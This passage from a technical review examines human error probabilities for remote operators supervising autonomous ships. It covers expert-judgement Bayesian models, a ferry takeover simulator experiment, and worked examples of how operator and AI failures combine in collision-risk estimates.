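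A small network with invented numbers illustrates the calculation. Suppose experts think that the operator is fatigued in 20% of emergencies, and that a fatigued operator misses the first signs of trouble with a probability of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a rested one. The HEP for perception is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.036. Without fatigue it would be 0.02, so fatigue accounts for almost half of it. The analyst can also work backwards. If an operator has missed the signs, the probability that they were fatigued rises from 0.20 to (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ 0.036, or 0.56.

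Zhang and colleagues calculate one human error probability (HEP) for each stage of emergency response and use a sensitivity analysis to rank the causes of error. Their HEPs apply once an emergency has begun. The journal article *A probabilistic model of human error assessment for autonomous cargo ships* (2020) presents a closely related model, so an analyst should not treat the two as independent estimates.

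### From expert ratings to a reliability of 0.888

In *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimated that a remote operator controlling a ship with nobody on board has a reliability of 0.888. This is an error probability of 0.112, or about one in nine. They combined CREAM with evidential reasoning and a Bayesian network. Earlier studies had used parts of this combination for conventional shipping, including *An Evidential Reasoning-Based CREAM to Human Reliability Analysis in Maritime Accident Process* by Wu, Yan and Wang.

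Evidential reasoning is a way to combine opinions when experts disagree or are unsure. Each expert divides their belief among the possible ratings instead of choosing one. Suppose two experts judge how the ROC's interface affects the operator. The first puts 0.8 of their belief on "reduces reliability" and 0.2 on "no significant effect", and the second puts 0.6 and 0.4. (These numbers, and those in the rest of the example, are invented.)

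1. The analyst gives each expert a weight of 0.5 and multiplies their beliefs by it. The first expert now commits 0.4 to "reduces" and 0.1 to "no effect", and the other 0.5 stays uncommitted. The second commits 0.3 and 0.2, also with 0.5 uncommitted.
2. A rating gains support when both experts back it, or when one backs it and the other is uncommitted. For "reduces", this gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.47. For "no effect", the same calculation gives 0.17.
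3. The analyst discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other or are both uncommitted, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The combined belief is 0.47 ÷ 0.64, or 0.73, for "reduces" and 0.27 for "no effect".

A simple average would have given 0.70 and 0.30. Evidential reasoning gives "reduces" more weight because it treats the experts' agreement on it as extra evidence. This is sensible if they reached their views separately, but less so if both learned them from the same papers. The method also lets an expert leave some belief unassigned. If the second expert had put 0.6 on "reduces", 0.2 on "no effect" and left 0.2 unassigned, the combined result would be 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07 unassigned.

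The analyst then uses CREAM's nine conditions to determine which of its four control modes applies. With a Bayesian network, the analyst can use the divided beliefs directly and obtain a probability for each mode instead of looking up a single mode. The network needs a table with a rule for every combination of ratings, and even with only two possible ratings per condition, nine conditions give 512 combinations. *Use of evidential reasoning for eliciting Bayesian subjective probabilities* describes how evidential reasoning can also help to fill in such tables, which would otherwise take experts a great deal of work.

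Suppose seven conditions are certain, and the operator's control is opportunistic if the interface and the available time both reduce reliability, but tactical otherwise. The belief that the interface reduces reliability is 0.73, and the belief that the available time does is 0.60. If the two are independent, the probability of opportunistic control is 0.73 × 0.60, or about 0.44, and the probability of tactical control is 0.56. A slight change in one expert's opinion now shifts these probabilities a little instead of changing the control mode.

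To get a single HEP, the analyst needs a representative value for each mode. One choice is the geometric midpoint of its range, which is 0.01 for tactical control, 0.071 for opportunistic and 0.32 for scrambled. The HEP is then 0.44 × 0.071 + 0.56 × 0.01, or 0.037, and the reliability is 0.963. With ordinary midpoints, the same opinions would give an HEP of 0.14, nearly four times as high, because CREAM's ranges are so wide.

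Sezer and colleagues' HEP of 0.112 is just above CREAM's range for tactical control, which ends at 0.1. However, different mixes of control modes can produce the same figure. If each mode's HEP is taken as the geometric midpoint of its range, an operator who is in opportunistic control 83% of the time and scrambled control 17% of the time would have an HEP of 0.112. So would an operator who is in tactical control two-thirds of the time and scrambled control the rest. The first operator needs better support throughout the watch, while the second mainly needs help in the situations that lead to scrambled control. A designer would therefore learn more from the probabilities of the modes than from the final reliability figure.

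In *A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability*, Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini (2020) found that Bayesian models of this type, which use the rules of CREAM and SPAR-H, did worse on simulated offshore evacuations than models built from data.

### A ranking of collision-avoidance errors

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, studied remotely controlled ships that still have a crew on board. They extracted nine collision-avoidance tasks from Chinese accident reports on conventional ships. Ten experts (seven academics and three ship's officers) then discussed how these tasks could go wrong under remote control, producing a list of 14 errors.

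For each error, the experts judged how often it would occur, how severe the consequences would be, and how likely it was to escape detection. They divided their belief among five levels for each question. For confusing information on the screen, for example, they put 38% on a "high" frequency, 40% on "average", 20% on "low" and 2% on "very low". A Bayesian network combined the three judgements into one distribution over five levels of risk. Zhou and colleagues scored these levels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and took the weighted average. Five of the 14 results were:

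| Error | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Poor interaction with the system and a failed handover | 70.0 | 1 |
| Lack of emergency experience and errors of judgement | 61.2 | 2 |
| Confusing information on the screen | 52.5 | 3 |
| Requesting data from the wrong ship | 27.6 | 13 |
| Carrying out an operation on the wrong ship | 21.8 | 14 |

An analyst cannot convert these scores into HEPs, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of handovers fail. A frequent but harmless error could have the same score as a rare and disastrous one, and the experts never had to say what probability a "high" frequency stood for.

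The experts clearly separated the top two errors from the rest, but the third to seventh places lie within three points of each other, which is too close for a reliable order. The score for confusing information is between 52.5 and 53.5, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and the fourth-placed error scores 51.8. The low scores for the two wrong-ship errors are more informative, because they contrast with the attention task analysts have given to commands sent to the wrong ship. However, the experts were judging ships with a crew who could step in, and they might worry more about a wrong-ship command if nobody was on board.

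Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model is logically consistent, for instance whether a higher frequency rating always raises the score. The model passed, but it would have passed even if every expert had been wrong about the errors.

### A master on board and an operator ashore

When a ship has both a ROC and a master on board, one person's failure can affect the other. Abramowicz-Gerigk, Burciu and Smacki (2025), in *Human Factor in MASS Shipping*, represent this with a Bayesian model. They put the reliability of the operator at 0.89, that of the master at 0.87 and that of the voyage at 0.57, and then show what happens when one or both people are certain to succeed or fail:

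| Operator's reliability | Master's reliability | Voyage reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the operator fails, the master's probability of failure rises from 0.13 to 0.52. THERP's formula for high dependence gives a similar value, 0.54, when applied to the master's human error probability of 0.08 when the operator succeeds. In this model, both people fail on about 5.7% of voyages, compared with 1.4% if their failures were independent. The master is therefore a much weaker safeguard than one would expect from the reliability of 0.87.

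Abramowicz-Gerigk and colleagues conclude that two highly reliable people can significantly improve the reliability of a voyage, but their table shows it rising only from 0.57 to 0.64 when both become perfect. The remaining 0.36 of unreliability must come from something else. An analyst who read 1 − 0.57 as a human error probability would therefore attribute failures to these two people that they could not prevent.

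In a second example, the operator and the master each consider whether to change course to avoid another vessel. The model starts with a 0.6 probability that changing course will help. This rises to 0.64 if the operator favours the change, 0.68 if the master does and 0.72 if both do. The article presents this as confirmation that two matching opinions make the voyage safer. But the inputs are assumptions, and they describe an operator with poor judgement, who favours changing course in 60% of the cases where it would help and 50% of those where it would make things worse. The calculation also treats the two opinions as independent, whereas the first example has strong dependence.

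### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Task | Method | Source of inputs | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Emergency response under remote navigation | THERP and Bayesian network | Expert judgement with fuzzy sets | An HEP each for perception, decision and execution | Per stage of an emergency |
| Liu and colleagues | 21 steps of a remotely controlled voyage | SLIM, with CREAM as a check | Five experts | HEPs from 0.00002 to 0.171 | Per task |
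| Gargadennec | Nine errors by a ferry operator | SPAR-H | One analyst | HEPs from 0.0005 to 0.706 ashore | Per task |
| Sezer and colleagues | Remote control of a ship without crew | CREAM, Bayesian network and evidential reasoning | Expert judgement | Error probability of 0.112 | Per operation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Collision avoidance with a crew on board | Risk scoring, Bayesian network and evidential reasoning | Ten experts | Scores from 21.8 to 70.0 | Per type of error, not a probability |
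| Abramowicz-Gerigk and colleagues | Voyage with a master on board and an operator ashore | Bayesian model | Assumed values | Failure probability of 0.11 for the operator and 0.43 for the voyage | Per voyage |

All six studies depend on judgement or assumption for whatever is specific to remote operation. Four used expert panels, one used a single analyst, and the sixth gives example values without observations to support them. None counted errors made by remote operators at work. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions* names the lack of historical failure data as one of two main obstacles to calculating such risks.

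Only one estimate in the table, by Abramowicz-Gerigk and colleagues, dates from 2025 or 2026. Other recent safety analyses, such as the one by Hasbullah and Theotokatos, identify unsafe actions without giving HEPs.

Error probabilities are most safely compared within a single study. Gargadennec's figures for the operator on board and ashore come from the same method and the same analyst, so any general tendency to rate too harshly would affect both. The ratio between them is therefore more credible than either figure, although it still depends on guesses about the ROC.

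Liu and colleagues' HEPs can be compared with Gargadennec's because both are per task. For collision avoidance, Liu and colleagues give 0.149, while Gargadennec's probabilities for three takeover errors ashore range from 0.43 to 0.60. This is reasonable agreement for two different ships and methods. For failing to notice a message or an alert, the published values are 0.00002, 0.0037 and 0.03, so the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest. The tasks differ, since Gargadennec's operator checks a display before departure and Liu and colleagues' operator monitors a ship at sea. An analyst could still justify almost any assumption about a supervisor's attention by choosing among these values.

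Sezer and colleagues' operator reliability of 0.888 is for a ship without a crew, while Abramowicz-Gerigk and colleagues' similar figure of 0.89 is for a ship with a master on board. The similarity is not evidence that either figure is right, because the 0.89 is not based on observations.

Reliability figures for whole operations are also hard to compare with each other. Gargadennec cites two SPAR-H studies of crewed ships. One gives a reliability of 0.606 for a rescue-boat drill. The other, Elidolu's *Applying evidential reasoning extended SPAR-H modelling to analyse human reliability* (2023), gives 0.652 for unloading a crude oil tanker. The figure for remote operation is higher, at 0.888, but this does not necessarily mean remote operation is safer, because the methods differ and an operation with more steps will usually have a lower reliability even if people perform each step equally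 well.

Even with the right unit, an analyst still has to find a sub-task that matches the operator's task. Liu and colleagues list two that could represent a takeover: continuous collision avoidance (HEP 0.149) and intervening when the perception system detects a risk (HEP 0.001). For the ship in the earlier example, which requested 40 takeovers a year, the first HEP gives six failures a year and the second gives one in 25 years. Neither sub-task covers an unannounced failure. The closest is setting the autopilot and keeping a continuous watch (HEP 0.009), but this figure combines a brief action with hours of monitoring and is the same however long the watch lasts.

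## What have experiments with remote operators found?

Most published human error probabilities (HEPs) for remote operators are expert estimates. Researchers can also put an operator in charge of a failing AI in a simulator and count the operator's errors. Cheng and colleagues did this with a small passenger ferry and calculated HEPs from the results.

### The milliAmpere2 experiment

The ferry was a simulated copy of milliAmpere2, the Trondheim vessel for which Gargadennec estimated error probabilities with SPAR-H. Of the 32 participants, half were licensed navigators, most of them qualified for ships of any size, and half regularly played video games. Hardly any seafarers have experience with autonomous ships, so the researchers wanted to know whether gamers, who are used to simulated environments, would do as well.

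Each test began with the ferry crossing the canal on its own at 3 knots while the participant watched the screens. When a boat came within 40 metres, the AI slowed the ferry to a stop to let it pass, as its designers intended. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, approaching at about 5 knots. The AI could not handle two boats at once, so the second boat would hit the ferry unless the participant intervened. To take over, the participant pressed a button on a control panel, then steered with a joystick.

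Cheng and colleagues varied five conditions, each with two settings:

- Experience: navigator or gamer.
- Waiting time: 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring before the danger arose, intended to produce different levels of boredom.
- Task complexity: one ferry and fewer than ten boats, or three ferries and fifteen boats.
- Available time: 20 or 60 seconds between the second boat setting off and the collision.
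- Takeover request: on or off.

The experimenters controlled the available time by moving the second boat's starting point. At 5 knots, it would start about 50 metres away for the 20-second trials and about 150 metres away for the 60-second ones.

The simulator recorded the vessels' positions five times a second. A takeover counted as timely if the participant pressed the button before the collision was due, even by only a second. To count as adequate as well, it had to happen while both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the two vessels. The second boat would cover that distance in six seconds, so a participant with 20 seconds available had about 14 seconds to take over adequately. The researchers also measured how close the boats came afterwards, and asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the danger in advance and whether they had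 followed a strategy.

### From trials to a Bayesian network

Cheng and colleagues built their Bayesian network in three steps.

1. They tested whether each of the five conditions affected each of five measures of performance, using analysis of variance. This test compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. If the result was statistically significant, they drew an arrow from the condition to the measure. Three conditions had a significant effect on takeover time: available time (p < 0.0001), the takeover request (p = 0.007) and task complexity (p = 0.035). Waiting time (p = 0.16) and experience (p = 0.99) did not.
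2. They filled in the probabilities by counting. If three of four participants took over in time under a given combination of conditions, the network's probability of a timely takeover under those conditions was 0.75.
3. They combined the measures into two outcomes, one for the takeover and one for the manoeuvre that followed. A late takeover was a failure, and a timely one was adequate or inadequate depending on the distance to the boats.

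Experience had no significant effect on any of the five measures, so the network leaves it out. These are the probabilities for a timely takeover:

| Available time | Ferries | Takeover request | Timely takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | On | 1.00 |
| 20 seconds | One | Off | 0.75 |
| 20 seconds | Three | On | 0.75 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Off | 0 |
| 60 seconds | One or three | On or off | 1.00 |

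The analyst calculates a human error probability by entering the known conditions and averaging over the others. Suppose the analyst knows only that the operator has three ferries. With 20 seconds available, the chance of a late takeover is 0.25 with a request and 1 without, which averages 0.625. With 60 seconds, it is 0 either way. Averaging 0.625 and 0 gives 0.31, the takeover failure probability that Cheng and colleagues report for the complex task. The same calculation gives 0.06 for one ferry and 0.19 for all conditions together.

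These averages weight 20 seconds and 60 seconds equally because the experiment did. In a canal where only one hazard in ten left the operator 20 seconds, the overall HEP would be 0.04. An analyst can reuse the network for another canal only after replacing those weights with the frequency of each time limit there.

### Adequate takeovers and what followed

The probability of an adequate takeover, meaning one made before a boat was too close, was 0.69 with 60 seconds available and 0.20 with 20 seconds.

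The figure of 0.20 is probably too low. It is 0.625, the probability of taking over in time, multiplied by 0.3125 (five in 16), the probability of taking over at an adequate distance. Multiplying them is correct only if timeliness and distance are independent once the available time is known. The network has no arrow between the two, but a participant who took over at a safe distance could not have been late. If all five safe-distance takeovers were also timely, the probability of an adequate takeover was 5 ÷ 16, or 0.31. Even with this higher figure, the shorter time cut the probability by more than half.

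For the manoeuvre after the takeover, the network gives a probability of 0.13 for failure, meaning a collision, 0.75 for inadequate performance and 0.12 for adequate performance, which required a strategy and a safe distance from both boats throughout. The 88% of manoeuvres that fall short of adequate include minor lapses, as does the 90% error rate implied by Gargadennec's estimates for takeovers ashore. That is the only reason the two figures are close, though the similarity may make the 90% look less implausible. For an analyst who needs the probability of a collision, 0.13 is the appropriate figure.

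### Thirty-two trials and ten collisions

The number of trials for each combination of conditions can be worked out from Cheng and colleagues' results, although they do not state it. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, one for each participant. The table of timely takeovers divides these trials into eight groups of four, which fits its probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 1. It therefore implies six late takeovers, with four in one group and one in each of two others.

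However, the article also mentions ten sessions in which a collision happened before the takeover. It defines a late takeover as one that comes after the collision, so this number should match its count of late takeovers.

The results for the manoeuvres, which leave out those ten sessions, show where the discrepancy lies. With 60 seconds available and a 5-minute wait, the proportions of good, moderate and bad outcomes are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, which are eighths, so all eight trials are present. After a 30-minute wait they are 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167, which are sixths, so two trials are missing. These 14 manoeuvres leave eight of the 22 for the 20-second trials. The proportions of collisions after the takeover mean that there were 13 moderate outcomes in total, and only one division of the eight manoeuvres fits that number.

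| Available time | Waiting time | Trials | Manoeuvres analysed | Implied collisions before takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 32 | 22 | 10 |

Two of the ten collisions therefore seem to have happened with 60 seconds available, although the network treats every takeover with 60 seconds as timely. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but some participants may have hit the first boat or a quay, collisions that the simulator also logged, and then pressed the button before the second boat was due.

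The human error probabilities (HEPs) depend heavily on how failures are counted. Counting ten failures instead of six raises the overall probability of takeover failure from 0.19 to 0.31. The probability rises from 0 to 0.125 (2 in 16) with 60 seconds available, and from 0.375 to 0.5 (8 in 16) with 20 seconds. More time still appears to help, but chance alone would produce a difference in collisions as large as eight against two about one time in twenty.

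Even without this discrepancy, groups of four are too small to establish an HEP. If the true HEP were 0.5, all four participants would still succeed about 6% of the time, so a group with no failures does not rule out an HEP that high. One failure in four is compatible with an HEP anywhere from less than 0.01 to about 0.8. Pooling all 16 trials with 60 seconds gives a better estimate, but zero failures would still be compatible with an HEP of up to 0.17, and two failures with an HEP of roughly 0.02 to 0.38.

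Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and their probabilities are uncertain. The ordering of conditions is more reliable than the probabilities, particularly for the extreme case. Among participants with 20 seconds, all four who had three ferries and no request were late, while all four who had one ferry and a request were on time.

### Attention, boredom and experience

The HEPs apply to a person who is already watching. Cheng and colleagues used H-SIA to identify seven possible errors, including failing to monitor the screens and failing to see or hear the alert. They left these two out of the experiment because participants had to keep watching and the request was visible and audible. In a real ROC, an operator might be talking to a colleague or looking at another ship, and the analyst would have to account for the probability of such distractions separately.

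This matters most for unannounced failures. Participants who received no takeover request had to notice the second boat themselves, but the test was short and the researchers had told them to watch the screen. A supervisor on an ordinary night has no reason to expect a failure in the next half hour. The experiment also did not measure unnecessary takeovers, although participants who expect a test may be quick to intervene.

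The longer wait was 30 minutes, whereas a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours. Cheng and colleagues chose 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment may have captured only the beginning of the decline.

The length of the wait significantly affected the distance at takeover, whether the participant had a strategy, and how close the boats came afterwards, but the results do not fit the usual account of boredom. With 20 seconds available, half of the participants who manoeuvred after a 30-minute wait kept both boats at a safe distance, while none of those who manoeuvred after a 5-minute wait did. The implied collisions before takeover follow the same pattern, with two of eight after the long wait and six of eight after the short one. Chance would produce a difference that large about 13% of the time, so it is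 not good evidence that waiting helps, but an analyst could not use it to justify a multiplier for boredom either.

Finding no effect of experience is also weak evidence that navigators and gamers perform equally well. With 16 people in each group, if three navigators had been late, at least ten gamers would have had to be late for the difference to be significant in a standard test of two proportions. The task also gave navigators few chances to use their training. They steered a ferry of about eight metres with a joystick among boats of similar size, and did not have to judge how a large ship would turn or how the collision regulations applied in a crowded strait. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future tests divide experience into separate skills, such as knowledge of navigation and familiarity with the interface.

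The complex task had both more ferries and more traffic, so the results do not show how much of its effect on takeover time came from having to watch three ferries.

### One vessel or several

The data came from a larger experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The 32 participants each had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected the critical event and handed over control. The second time, participants had to detect the event themselves. They performed worse when supervising three vessels rather than one, when they had 20 seconds to intervene rather than 60, and when they had no decision support system. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance.

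These findings agree with those of Cheng and colleagues, but they are not an independent replication because the two studies share a laboratory, several authors and at least some of the data. Each participant completed two interventions, which would make 64 in total, but the proportions Cheng and colleagues published fit only about half that number.

The fixed order in the larger experiment also makes it harder to compare announced and unannounced events. By the second event, participants had practised an intervention and knew what kind of danger to expect, which may have made the unannounced event easier than it would have been on its own. One article also describes the fifth condition as a takeover request, while the other describes it as a decision support system. If both refer to the same display, its benefit may have come partly from information that a simple alarm would not provide.

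The result for experience changed between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, which has the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in favour of the gamers. In the published article, neither group did better than the other. Because the result depends this much on the analysis, it is a poor reason to recruit gamers or to insist on master mariners.

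Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment in *Foundation models on the bridge* as controlled evidence on supervising one vessel or three. They say there is limited evidence for supervising several vessels, and they know of no published demonstration that one operator can do so reliably in realistic conditions.

In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a smaller and earlier study from a different laboratory, Arholm (2019) asked 13 men at the Dutch research institute MARIN to monitor one, three or six simulated vessels. The participants, aged 21 to 72, included maritime students and former mariners. Each completed four scenarios. Nothing went wrong in the first, so that participants would come to trust the automation, and Arholm staged an incident in each of the other three. Participants with three or six vessels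 reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload than those with one.

The 13 participants were split into three groups averaging just over four people, so one unusually confident participant could noticeably change a group's result. Arholm's conclusion that the interface could not support more than one vessel also relies on how aware participants felt. Those feelings may not match performance, since an operator can avoid every collision while feeling overloaded or miss a boat while feeling well informed. Arholm did record reaction times and how close vessels came to each other, which are better suited to estimating HEPs. The study supports the Norwegian finding that going from one vessel to three makes the work harder, but does not show how much harder.

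### How long a takeover takes

Cheng and colleagues found that 20 seconds was often too short. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. But "takeover time" has no single definition. Cheng and colleagues measured it up to the moment the participant pressed the button, which could be before the participant understood the situation. An operator may press the button immediately and then need another two minutes to decide which way to turn.

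Experience on crewed ships suggests that this second part can take minutes. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until someone asks for help.

On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. In their most stressful emergencies, they needed 3.1 minutes and had an average of 8.1 minutes available. These times come from the masters' memories and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would not have to make.

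The remote operator may also need more time because messages and alarms may be the only information available early in a takeover from an AI. A master called to the bridge can ask the officer there what is wrong. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 of 37 rated the bridge's messages and alarms as effective.

The masters' answers also varied widely around the average. For an emergency, nine of the 47 answered five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. At 14 knots, the container ship in the earlier examples would travel 0.7 nautical miles in three minutes and 2.3 in ten. An analyst who compared only the average response time with the average time available would conclude that masters have five minutes to spare and overlook the slowest ones. IDHEAS avoids this by comparing whole distributions, but a normal distribution would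 probably fit the survey's answers poorly because they include a few very long times.

Like the ferry experiment, the survey found no benefit from experience. The correlation between years of experience and the time masters said they needed was almost exactly zero. But all 47 respondents were qualified masters, so the survey cannot show whether a master would respond faster than someone who had never been to sea.

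*Features of the time required by navigator to respond* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) examines how long navigators need for emergency collision avoidance when the automation on a crewed ship suddenly transfers control to the officer on board. An analyst could use such timings for the diagnosis and the manoeuvre, but would have to adjust them for the data delay and the missing physical cues in a ROC.

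### Noticing a failure without an alarm

The most direct maritime evidence on unannounced failures comes from a 2018 study of 12 participants by Pazouki and colleagues, which Arholm summarises. All but one of those without specific training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. Pazouki and colleagues attributed this to ineffective monitoring and over-reliance on the automation. The sample is far too small to provide an HEP, but the result supports estimating unannounced failures separately and suggests that training may help.

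Arholm also reviews older experiments from outside shipping, which help explain the result. Norman Mackworth's 1950 test, in which people watched a clock hand for skipped seconds, showed the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described. In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that the more reliable the automation was, the less likely people were to detect a failure. A simulator in which the AI fails once in every short session may therefore make operators look more vigilant than they would be with an AI that fails once a year.

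Experience can even make over-reliance worse. In a 1994 study by Riley, pilots over-relied on automation more often than students did, although the task had nothing to do with flying. So a former captain will not necessarily be the first to notice when a ship's AI is wrong. Experience may still help overall, because a captain who does notice the error may handle the ship better afterwards.

### Studies of operator decisions

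At the University of Southampton, Lynch studied operators' decisions but did not time any takeovers. Lynch compared what happened when the uncrewed military aircraft WK050 crashed during a landing attempt with what was supposed to happen, to find lessons for uncrewed ships. Lynch also interviewed people about what an operator would expect, notice and do, and used the answers to write principles for design and training. The principles cover operators' expectations of the automation, their supervisory role, the handling of digital information, and recovery from faults.

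Lynch also predicted operators' errors from a step-by-step description of an environmental survey, and observed teams of people and machines to develop a list of behaviours for observers to look for. These include monitoring performance, communicating clearly and supporting other team members.

This work could improve the next simulator study, although it does not produce an HEP. Cheng and colleagues tested one person at a time, so their results include no miscommunication between colleagues and no mistakes caught by a colleague. An experimenter could use Lynch's behaviours to score both in a team of operators. The scores would help explain why one team took over late and another did not, which cannot be learned from the time of a button press.

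### Newer experiments

Man and Persson note that much of the research is still conceptual or relies on simulation. Some newer studies use data from real ships or test different kinds of failure.

*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme in which a captain monitors four vessels from recorded voyages. The captain sees charts, navigation data and voyage plans, and hears sound from inside and outside the ships, while sensors record eye movements, heart activity and body movement. Recordings of real traffic are more realistic than a scripted canal. However, recorded ships cannot respond to commands, so the experiment can measure how the captain divides attention between vessels but not whether a takeover would succeed.

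Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues, in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, test what operators know about the situation when the remote system breaks down during automatic navigation. The experimenter freezes the simulation and asks the operator about it. This reveals gaps in knowledge that an operator might not admit to, or even be aware of, in an interview after the test. However, the pauses interrupt the task, so researchers should be careful about measuring takeover times in the same trial.

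The choice of measure also limits some other studies. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* reports an experiment that recorded the timing of operators' responses during transfers of authority, but not their workload or trust. Such data can show that an operator responded slowly, but not why. *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares people's collision-avoidance decisions with those of an AI. If the AI's decision is the standard, an operator who correctly overrides a bad plan will get a lower score for doing so. Judging each encounter independently of the AI's decision would avoid this.

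In their 2025 review of interfaces for autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing operators' competence with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. The ferry experiment covered only the last two. Delayed video could change its main result. If the video reached the ROC five seconds late, an operator with 20 seconds available would lose a quarter of that time before seeing the second boat move.

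## How does operator error combine with failure of the AI in a risk estimate?

To estimate the risk of a collision, an analyst has to know the operator's human error probability (HEP), how often the ship needs help, and what happens if the operator fails. Event trees and fault trees combine this information.

An event tree starts with a problem, such as the AI meeting a situation it cannot handle, and then branches on whether the operator takes over successfully, whether the ship enters its fallback state, and whether the other vessel moves out of the way. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the first event by the probability of each later branch on a path. A fault tree works backwards from the collision. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, such as "the AI chooses an unsafe course" and "the operator does not correct it". An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough,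 such as the operator missing the alert or turning too late.

In both diagrams, the operator's failure matters only after the AI has failed, so the HEP must be the probability that the operator fails given that the AI has failed. This is often higher than the operator's average HEP, because situations in which the AI fails tend to be harder than ordinary traffic.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the AI meets a situation it cannot handle once every 500 hours, or 20 times in 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year of continuous sailing. It alerts the operator to half of these failures. The operator fails in 2% of the cases with an alert and 30% of the cases without one.

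Loss of control = 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.30 = 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 times in 10,000 hours

The operator fails in 16% of cases on average, but unannounced failures account for 94% of the risk. Halving the HEP for announced failures, perhaps with a better alarm, would only reduce the total from 3.2 to 3.1. If the AI could instead detect and announce half of the failures it now misses, the total would drop to 1.8.

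Loss of control here means that neither the AI nor the operator has handled the situation. Many such cases would end harmlessly, but the fallback state helps mainly with announced failures, because something on board has to detect the problem before the fallback can start. If the fallback kept the ship safe in 90% of the announced cases that the operator missed, and in none of the unannounced ones, the total would still be 3.02.

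### Causes that the operator and the AI share

Analysts often know the average failure rates of the AI and the operator separately. Multiplying these rates is correct only if the two fail independently.

Fog can make both the AI and the operator more likely to miss a vessel, so multiplying their average miss probabilities can underestimate how often both miss it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one encounter in ten happens in fog. In clear weather, the AI misses a vessel with a probability of 0.001 and the operator with a probability of 0.02. In fog, these rise to 0.02 and 0.40. The averages over all encounters are 0.0029 for the AI and 0.058 for the operator, and their product is 0.00017. But the probability that both miss the vessel is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.00082, nearly five times as high. Fog accounts for a tenth of the encounters but more than two-thirds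 of the AI's misses, so the operator's HEP after a miss by the AI is 0.28 instead of 0.058.

In this example, the operator and the AI are independent within each kind of weather. The dependence comes entirely from the changing conditions, a mechanism that Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes for systems with backup components. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for a person and a computer that look for the same thing:

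Chance that both fail = average for the machine × average for the person + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. In the fog example it is 0.00065, about four times the product. It can be negative, which means the AI and the operator are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. This would happen if the AI had trouble mainly with things an operator recognises at a glance, such as a tug with a tow.

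To account for fog, an analyst can split the event tree by visibility before entering any human error probabilities (HEPs). Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, similarly models a self-driving vehicle's probability of catastrophic failure per mile separately for different driving conditions.

If salt covers a camera that both the AI and the operator rely on, that one fault makes both fail. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of encounters, and that for other reasons the AI fails in 1% and the operator in 5%, independently of each other. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give a 0.00056 probability that both fail, but the correct figure is 0.0015. Two-thirds of that comes from the camera, and improving the AI's software or the operator's training would not remove it. The fault tree therefore needs a separate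 entry for the covered camera, connected to both failures.

A lost data link prevents the operator from helping. This equipment failure does not change the HEP, but it lowers the chance of a rescue. If the link were down in 1% of the announced failures in the worked example, the chance that no help arrives would rise from 2% to 3%. The link might be down more often when the AI fails, however, because the two failures can share a cause. A power fault might disable both the AI's computer and the antenna, or the ship might lose the signal in a crowded harbour, where the AI is also more likely to fail. If the link were down in 10% of announced failures, no help would arrive in 12% of them.

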